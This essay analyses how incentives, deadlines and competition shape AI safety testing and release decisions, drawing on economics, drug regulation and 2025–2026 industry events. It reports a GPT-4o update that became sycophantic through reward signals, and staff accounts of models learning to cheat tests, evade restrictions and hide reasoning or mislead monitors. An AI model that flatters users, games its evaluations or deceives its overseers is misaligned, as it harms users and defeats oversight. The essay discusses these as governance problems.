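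A public ranking can quickly change what people work on. The American Bazaar reported that Sam Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on key benchmarks. He shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more personal and more reliable. None of the shelved projects was safety work, but no ranking of how well organisations run safety tests has comparable influence.

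In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr described how organisations reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for publishing research. Kerr attributed this partly to managers' preference for objective measures and easily visible behaviour.

The same problem can also make people too cautious. Kerr argued that doctors treat too readily because they may be sued for sending a sick patient home but rarely suffer for treating a healthy one. Staff at an AI company, by contrast, have more reason to avoid delay than risk, because everyone notices a late launch, while a risky launch usually causes no harm and so goes unpunished.

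### The multitask model

Holmström and Milgrom turned this problem into mathematics in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple case, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure the results of only one. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each, and effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring. Workers take some satisfaction in their jobs, so for a fixed salary they will do a reasonable amount of both. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, they do more of that task and less of the other. The best bonus per unit of measured output is

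α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes burdensome to the worker, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator therefore subtracts the value of the work lost from the value of the work gained. The denominator shrinks the bonus further if the worker dislikes risk (r) or the measure is noisy (σ²).

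If a bonus displaces work worth as much as the work it adds, the best bonus is zero. Holmström and Milgrom also consider a product that is worthless unless the worker does both tasks. If the worker has no preference between the tasks, the best contract is a fixed salary, however little the worker fears risk.

A hypothetical example shows that even a small bonus can be harmful. A team has 100 person-weeks before a launch to split between improving a model and testing it. Each person-week of improvement is worth $100,000 to the company. Without testing, there is a 20% chance of a fault that costs $50 million, and every 20 person-weeks of testing halves that chance. The team cares about the company's result as if it owned 1% of the company. The company then offers the team a bonus for each person-week's worth of improvement, as measured by a benchmark.

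| Weeks of testing | Chance of the fault | Expected value to the company, before bonuses | Team's gain with no bonus | With a $1,000 bonus | With a $2,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 20 | 10% | $3 million | $30,000 | $110,000 | $190,000 |
| 40 | 5% | $3.5 million | $35,000 | $95,000 | $155,000 |
| 60 | 2.5% | $2.75 million | $27,500 | $67,500 | $107,500 |

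With no bonus, the team chooses 40 weeks of testing, which is also best for the company. A bonus of $1,000 cuts testing to 20 weeks, and $2,000 eliminates it. The larger bonus reduces expected value by $3.5 million and costs another $200,000.

The company may not notice, because the benchmark shows two-thirds more progress and four out of five launches still go well. Even five untested launches in a row have a 33% chance of all going well, so managers could believe for years that the bonus was working.

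The example assumes a fixed total amount of work, but a real bonus might make people work harder, which is the best argument for paying one. Engineers who would be ashamed of a serious fault would also need a larger bonus before they neglected testing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had several kinds of test in place when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

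Part of the cause was in reinforcement learning, where several reward signals score the model's answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

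In the review before launch, automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. One update had good figures but raised a few subjective doubts. The company released it because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

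The software developer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its expert testers. He is right that OpenAI did this, but the testers had not given a clear warning. Some worried about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. A company that cancelled an update whenever somebody felt uneasy would release very little. However, OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days and designed a test for whatever felt wrong.

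The favourable evidence was also weaker than it looked, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the update and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. A model trained to please users will probably do well in a test of whether they are pleased, so the A/B tests showed little about whether the answers were good for them.

A user can rate an answer in a second, but may need weeks to discover that it encouraged a bad decision. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A small A/B test can also miss rare harms, which could still affect many people because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

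Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training. The later shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that bad behaviour can now stop a release, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a popular model if the only evidence against it were a tester's unease.

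### Drug approvals before a deadline

One update cannot show how often pressure to launch leads to harm, but drug regulation provides data because regulators decide on many products and record what happens to them later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress set deadlines and let it charge companies fees. By 2012 it had six months to review priority drugs and ten months for most others.

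*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched in the weeks before review deadlines. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). This is evidence of a higher risk, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

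Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, added that it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If the FDA approved, say, 80% of drugs near the deadline, about 80% of withdrawals would involve those drugs even if the deadline did no harm. Researchers would have only the other 20% for comparison, so a few errors in the dates could change the result.

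Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked drug approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggest that a deadline cuts short the last stage of a review, when officials settle a drug's warnings and plan how to manage its risks. They explain that an agency might still put the deadline first because a missed deadline is easy to see and can quickly cost the agency money, whereas the damage to its reputation from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

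In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also disputed the 2008 study, so they were hardly neutral, but that does not mean they were wrong about the errors. Whether the FDA's formal deadlines made drugs less safe remains contested.

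*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals around dates that carry no official penalty. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. As far as the researchers knew, none of these countries formally judged its regulators on their output for the calendar year. They concluded that officials were trying to finish pending work before the month or year ended or a holiday began.

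Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening incidents and death. The December drugs did worst in years when regulators had approved few drugs earlier. The pattern held after controlling for the disease, the size of the market and priority status. The December drugs were also no more novel than others. But patients and doctors do not report every bad reaction, and popular drugs get more reports because more people take them.

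Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from the approvals, and they accept that rushing reviews might do good if regulators are usually too cautious.

This research is a reason to expect trouble when AI companies hurry to meet a launch date, but it can't be used to estimate how much. December is a better parallel than the FDA's legal deadlines because missing it carries no legal penalty, and the same is true of a developer conference or the end of a quarter. AI companies are probably more tempted to rush than FDA reviewers, who earn nothing from a drug's sales. Reviewers also have months to work, while outside testers of AI models have often had days. But a company can replace a faulty hosted model within a day, as OpenAI did, while a drug's harm may stay hidden for years.

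A similar study of AI releases would be difficult, because there are few frontier models and companies count incidents differently. If companies published the planned launch date, the date of the final test report and any later incidents for every release, researchers could check whether launches just before a conference or an earnings report are followed by more incidents than others.

### Buyers with a target for speed

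Organisations that buy AI can make the same mistake. The US Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 reportedly calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It is easy to measure whether that target is met, but much harder to measure whether users know when to distrust a model or have practised shutting it down.

A 30-day target allows about 21 working days. Suppose a unit needs ten working days to test a model on its own tasks, five to write rules of use, ten to train its staff and five for a rehearsal. The total is 30 working days, or six weeks, so the unit would miss the target unless it cut something or did several jobs at once. The rehearsal is the easiest to cut because nobody outside the unit will notice until something goes wrong.

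If the unit already had general rules for AI agents, it might need only one day to adapt them and four days to train staff on the differences. The work would then take 20 working days and just fit within the 30-day target. That target is therefore more reasonable for a replacement model that does a familiar job than for a new kind of system. Even then, serious findings can come after the unit starts using the model. A unit that met the target would have been using GPT-6 Astra for two months when AISI reported that the model could seize a well-defended network.

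The department has good reason to want speed, because armed forces can take years to adopt useful technology and an older model may have faults that its successor has fixed. It could keep the target but require each unit to report how many users had finished training and whether the rehearsal had worked. It would then count a unit as late if the unit put a model into use on day 30 without a rehearsal.

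### Staff concerns and a stock-market listing

Workers at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American companies, described similar pressures. On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that many of these people doubted the companies could safely release their most advanced models. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

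One of their fears is that a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them or get around its restrictions, which resembles Kerr's folly. Staff also said that some internal models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Axios reported that some employees feared executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* points out that the Axios report did not name these employees or include a response from executives to that charge. On the wider concerns, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

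Anonymous fears about executives' motives are weak evidence of what those executives will do. They are better evidence that some staff do not trust the company's incentives. That distrust is itself a problem, because a tester who expects managers to ignore a warning may not give one. Both companies can also point to actions, including OpenAI's training pauses and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has introduced Control Room, a system that lets staff watch and stop the computing jobs that models run inside the company.

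The Axios report came five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had reported in September that both companies were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, said Anthropic's listing raised a record $81 billion. The company's market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, Scripps News reported.

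Investors revalue a listed company every trading day, long before anyone can know whether its latest model is safe. They do not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the company's delays. Other news may have contributed, and we cannot tell from one day's trading how investors would respond if a rival took Anthropic's customers during a long delay. Amodei described the delays as costly, so he did not present them as a way to please investors.

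Anthropic has also moved engineers to safety and security work. Mathur reports that most of the dozens already moved came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. The next group of more than 100 includes senior technical leaders. Reassigning people is more direct than offering a bonus for safety, and it takes experienced staff away from work that would make models more capable.

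Holmström and Milgrom's model gives some support for separating tasks that an employer can measure easily from those it cannot, and giving them to different people. The employer can then reward the first group for results without tempting the second to neglect its work. But people in the second group still need a fair way to earn promotion. If Anthropic judged its security engineers by the number of faults they fixed, for example, they might fix many trivial ones and put off a difficult repair that mattered more.

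### Remedies with evidence behind them

The best evidence concerns who chooses and pays the testers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) instead assigned auditors at random to a randomly selected group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

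The experiment introduced these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's most dangerous ability. Still, the experiment gives good reason to worry about Anthropic paying Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, even if Accenture's staff are honest. A shared fund could pay evaluators instead, and a body outside the companies could assign them to models and ask a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

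The evidence for asking independent experts to record their advice is weaker. The FDA consults advisory committees on some drugs. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier studies, found that the agency's decisions strongly correlate with the committees' recommendations. When the FDA disagreed with a committee, it was usually more cautious. The correlation does not prove that the advice changed decisions, because officials and committees read the same evidence. It also does not show that giving the committees a veto would make drugs safer.

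### Remedies that remain proposals

Pay is the most obvious thing to change. A company could stop linking testers' and managers' bonuses to launch dates or benchmark scores. In the earlier example, removing the bonus restores the full 40 weeks of testing. If the company instead kept the $2,000 bonus but withheld it until a year had passed without the fault appearing, the team would gain most from 20 weeks of testing. That is better than no testing but only half of what the company needs, because the team would bear only a small part of a $50 million loss.

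Employees with no launch bonus may still hold shares that rise when a new model impresses investors, which creates a similar problem. Making them keep those shares for several years would tie more of their reward to what happens after the launch. This would not remove the conflict of interest, since a rare disaster might not occur before they sell.

A company can also pair each measure of success with a measure of its likely downside. If managers report how many users like an update, they should also report how often the updated model agrees with false or dangerous statements. The second measure must rely on different evidence from the first, or the company will repeat the mistake it made with thumbs-up ratings. Hands-on testing is still necessary to find faults that nobody has thought of yet.

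Managers could measure how well testing works by planting known faults. They might give testers a model trained to conceal one harmful behaviour, then record whether the testers find it and how long they take. This would measure the testers' performance even when no real disaster occurs. Testers should not know which models contain planted faults, and managers should change the faults often, because otherwise people will learn to pass the exercise.

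Testers also need managers who lose nothing when a launch is late. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. This could make the teams more independent of the person raising the money or leave them with less influence. The effect depends on whether their new managers also answer for launches, and whether the teams can take a disagreement to the board.

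Someone who delays a launch for a good reason should get credit even if the feared danger turns out not to exist. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He postponed the launch, a decision he called painful, although competitors were about to release models and he was completing an investment that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg.

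A manager should judge the safety staff by whether their warning was reasonable given what they knew at the time, because the result alone might make the week's delay look wasted. Rewarding every delay would also be a mistake, because testers would then find danger everywhere, like Kerr's doctors. A company could ask testers to write down how likely they think each danger is, compare many of these estimates with what the tests find, and give credit to testers whose estimates were honest and accurate, whether or not they stopped a launch.

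Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for rushed drug approvals that would also suit AI companies. Regulators could spread decisions more evenly through the year, or take a second look at some drugs approved during busy periods. An AI developer could avoid scheduling several launches for the same conference. If that isn't possible, it could require a second review before giving more people access to a model it launched in a rush.

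The last proposal is a recorded veto. A named person outside the product team could stop a launch, and anyone who overruled them would have to give reasons in writing. A vague doubt could trigger a hold of, say, five working days, during which testers would try to turn the doubt into a specific test. The person with the veto would then have to decide, so that a vague doubt could not block a model indefinitely. With such a hold in April 2025, the OpenAI testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong would have had a week to find out why.

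A veto over launches is worthless if nobody dares to use it, and outsiders cannot tell from an organisation chart whether anyone would. Companies could publish how many launches the veto holder delayed each year, how often executives overruled those decisions, and what happened to the models afterwards. If a company releases dozens of models and updates without any delay, either its staff find every fault well before launch or the veto has no effect in practice.

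## When a competitor releases first

Even a company that rewards caution may struggle to hold a model back once a rival has released a similar one. A delay then prevents a smaller share of the expected harm, because attackers may use the rival's model instead. It also costs the company more, because customers may switch too.

A competitor with strong safeguards can take customers from a company that is delaying its own release without much weakening the safety case for the delay. Customers may leave for any good product, but attackers benefit only if the competitor's model has the same dangerous ability and they can get past its safeguards. If the company then releases its model too, attackers have another set of safeguards to try. If each model has a 10% chance of suffering a universal jailbreak in a given month, and the chances are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one of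 the two will suffer one that month.

### Two payoff tables

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use game theory to analyse this kind of rivalry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their analysis, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defects if it doesn't. For a release, cooperating means waiting until the AI model has passed its gate.

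Suppose companies A and B have similar models. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, in invented units.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by releasing, whether or not B releases. If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. B faces the same choice, so in this Prisoner's Dilemma both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

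Now suppose that releasing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a product that skipped its tests.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A releases | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to wait if B waits, but still prefers to release if B releases. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

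A's best choice depends on p, the probability that B will wait. By the condition that Askell and colleagues use, A should wait if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

The payoff to A is a when both wait, b when A waits alone, c when A releases alone, and d when both release. In the Stag Hunt, the condition holds if p is above 50%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it never holds, because releasing always gives A one unit more than waiting.

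The companies in the Stag Hunt therefore need verification. If each can check that the other is waiting, both have a reason to keep waiting. Verification alone does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because if A confirms that B is waiting, A learns only that it can get 4 by releasing. Solving it also requires enforcement. A fine of two units for releasing early would make waiting the better choice whatever the other company did, but the regulator would still need verification to detect early releases.

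Real companies compete over many releases, which makes cooperation more likely. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can come to resemble a Stag Hunt, because a company that defects can expect competitors to retaliate in later rounds. But that threat is weak if a company believes the next model will decide the race.

### What makes waiting easier

Staged release can reduce what a company loses by waiting. If the company earns money from vetted customers during a delay, waiting alone might be worth 0.5 instead of 0. In the Stag Hunt, it would then need only a 33% chance that its rival will wait to justify waiting too. Close competition has the opposite effect. If it raises the value of releasing alone from 2 to 2.5, the company needs a 67% chance, and if it raises that value above 3, the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

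The more competitors a company has, the harder it is to trust that they will all wait. Suppose a single early release spoils the benefit of waiting, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back. A company with one rival can be fairly confident that the rival will wait, but with seven, the chance that all of them wait is only 48%, which is too low to justify waiting in the Stag Hunt above. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* also argues that it is hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

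Other industries have found ways to limit this kind of race. Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and customers keep drug companies from all competing by cutting safety, because they make unsafe products expensive. They add that the American nuclear industry's voluntary inspection body is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which is also voluntary, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions.

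The analysis assumes that companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues consider implausible but useful as a worst case. It also assumes that being first is valuable, although later companies can learn from the leader's mistakes. Finally, it treats the two companies in the tables as equals, though real rivals seldom are.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, allows for a gap between leader and follower and adds a case in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, showing a rival evidence of danger may slow it more than restricting its hardware would.

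### Rivalry in the companies' own policies

In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help that project. Its April 2025 policy deals with a careless rival instead. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It set four conditions:

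- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

One reason for this clause is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, while honest users still have their requests refused. Another is that without a published rule, a company under pressure might quietly lower its standards.

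But the clause ties OpenAI's standard to its least careful competitor. If a rival blocks 50% of harmful requests, OpenAI could claim to be more protective by blocking 60%, even if it previously required 99%. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, while it is losing customers. An outside tester could compare the two models and publish the result before the change takes effect.

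In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

If a company without a lead stops, it can expect a rival to take its place. Amodei gives another reason for staying near the front. He describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices, and argues that a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

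Critics reply that this reasoning can excuse almost anything. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Tech Trenches says Anthropic's earlier promise to slow down if every rival did the same "never has to be kept" because one rival will always refuse.

The February change is open to a similar objection. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months does not count as a significant lead, the condition for pausing will seldom apply. Anthropic still delayed its next training run that month without being bound by the old pledge, but dropping the pledge left outsiders with less to hold the company to.

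### A plan for pausing together

The most detailed scheme for joint restraint comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
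3. The developer, or a third party, notifies other developers, who take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when developers reach agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett say participants should not publish the weights of frontier models, because nobody can restrict access to weights once they have been downloaded. The pause starts only when a test finds sufficient danger, so companies would not be agreeing to a general slowdown.

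The scheme has four possible versions, which suit different payoffs. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause. In the third, they all use the same auditor, who can tell the others when one developer's model fails. This provides the verification that a Stag Hunt needs. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing, which suits a Prisoner's Dilemma.

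Alaga and Schuett do not define how dangerous a result must be before other developers should pause, or which models count as similar. A competitor would have an incentive to argue that its own model was different. A company that is behind might also exaggerate a danger, because it benefits when the leader has to stop. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous abilities, but this general support does not establish when one company's result should make all the others stop.

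### From the July letter to the November essays

Employees of leading AI companies addressed the pacing of AI development in an open letter in July 2026. Such a letter can pressure employers, but its signatories cannot commit their companies to anything.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that researchers would now have plenty to study in current models with the extra time.

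Support came quickly but was less specific than the plan. Sam Altman agreed with pacing and made the same promise on evaluators, while Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was among those who endorsed "variations" of it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

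Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's development, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A government that believes the winner takes everything will see a Prisoner's Dilemma even if the companies see a Stag Hunt.

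By early December, companies had agreed to some forms of inspection, but joint limits on capability or speed were still only proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic had both let in outside evaluators, and six companies had signed the non-binding White House accord. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reporting, which could help companies check on each other.

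The essays of 30 November differ on the remedy. OpenAI wants developers to share standards, partly because a company that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same. This is the problem in a Stag Hunt, and verification would help solve it. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI names neither a verifier nor a penalty. Amodei prefers a law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his September argument that regulation would cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A law suits a Prisoner's Dilemma, and is safer if nobody knows which game the companies are in, because enforcement works in both.

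Some promises are easier to verify than others. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model to the public, but not whether it is using the model internally. The New Indian Express compares this problem with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions. A joint delay of public releases is therefore easier to check than a limit on self-improvement, but companies could use the delay to race in private.

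### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, as when companies agree to limit production to keep prices high.

If the agreement's only purpose is to restrict output, the court treats it as illegal "per se". The court then does not examine the agreement's actual effects, and a safety argument is unlikely to succeed. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

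Companies therefore have more freedom to share safety work than to agree on a timetable. Holland & Knight contrast a collective promise to slow capabilities with joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timeline. The second arrangement looks much safer legally, but it doesn't solve the problem in the payoff tables, because each company can still release whenever it likes. A company can also delay its own model or give evaluators access without an agreement with its rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could pass on warnings, which might ease some of the legal concerns.

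Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". The American Conservative argues that pacing rules would create a cartel of established companies and that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic. A rival might share that last worry and have little reason to trust those evaluators.

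These objections are a good reason to keep any exemption narrow. It could let companies agree on a delay with a fixed end date after a model fails a specified test, as long as officials are present and a record is published. It should not let them discuss prices, customers or ordinary product plans. Consumers would still lose some of the benefits of competition, which OpenAI's essay itself says drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

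### Did rivals wait in 2026?

The record of 2026 only partly supports the claim that unilateral restraint is futile. If it were futile, rivals would quickly release equally dangerous models and nobody would copy the restrictions.

| Restraint | What rivals did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month, but kept its specialised cyber models for vetted users | Caught up in some abilities, with restrictions of its own |
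| OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions in September | Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon that month, and Anthropic introduced three tiers of cyber access in October | Similar restrictions |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | Anthropic launched a competing model the same day | Did not wait |
| Anthropic announced delays to training and releases on 30 November | OpenAI called for shared limits the same day | Too early to judge |

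Rivals adopted similar restrictions more readily than they delayed their own releases. They may have been responding to the same dangers rather than copying each other. OpenAI, for example, was already preparing trusted access months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The training pauses did not stop the competition either. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed its training in August, but Anthropic kept releasing models. Its Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, Tech Trenches notes. Despite Hassabis's support for pacing, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a weak source.

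According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by doing so. He has an interest in making the loss sound large. But the loss was not ruinous, since even Karpf, a critic, judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race.

The delay was also useful despite GPT-5.5, because partners in Project Glasswing repaired flaws while Mythos Preview was restricted, and those repairs protect users against attacks using any model. A delay is most likely to be worthwhile when a company uses the time for work that remains useful after a rival catches up.

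The best evidence that one company can influence another is that Altman promised embedded evaluators on the same day Anthropic did. Amodei describes one way such pressure works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his own account, and it is more plausible for practices that help with hiring than for long delays. A company can also make the same promise as a rival but do less. OpenAI's first evaluation programme, for example, was narrower than Anthropic's.

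### Checking an appeal to competition

A company that lowers its safeguards because of a rival should name the rival's model and publish evidence about it. Useful evidence would include which dangerous tasks the model can perform with its safeguards on, how easily testers bypassed those safeguards, and how the company's own model compares. A launch announcement or benchmark score alone doesn't show that the danger has changed. The exception allowing weaker safeguards should lapse if the rival repairs its own or withdraws the model.

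A joint pledge should say what each company will stop doing, who can inspect its records, and what happens if one of them breaks the promise. If a pledge to "pace" development includes none of these, each company has to guess whether the others are complying, and one that distrusts its rivals will release early even if it would rather wait.
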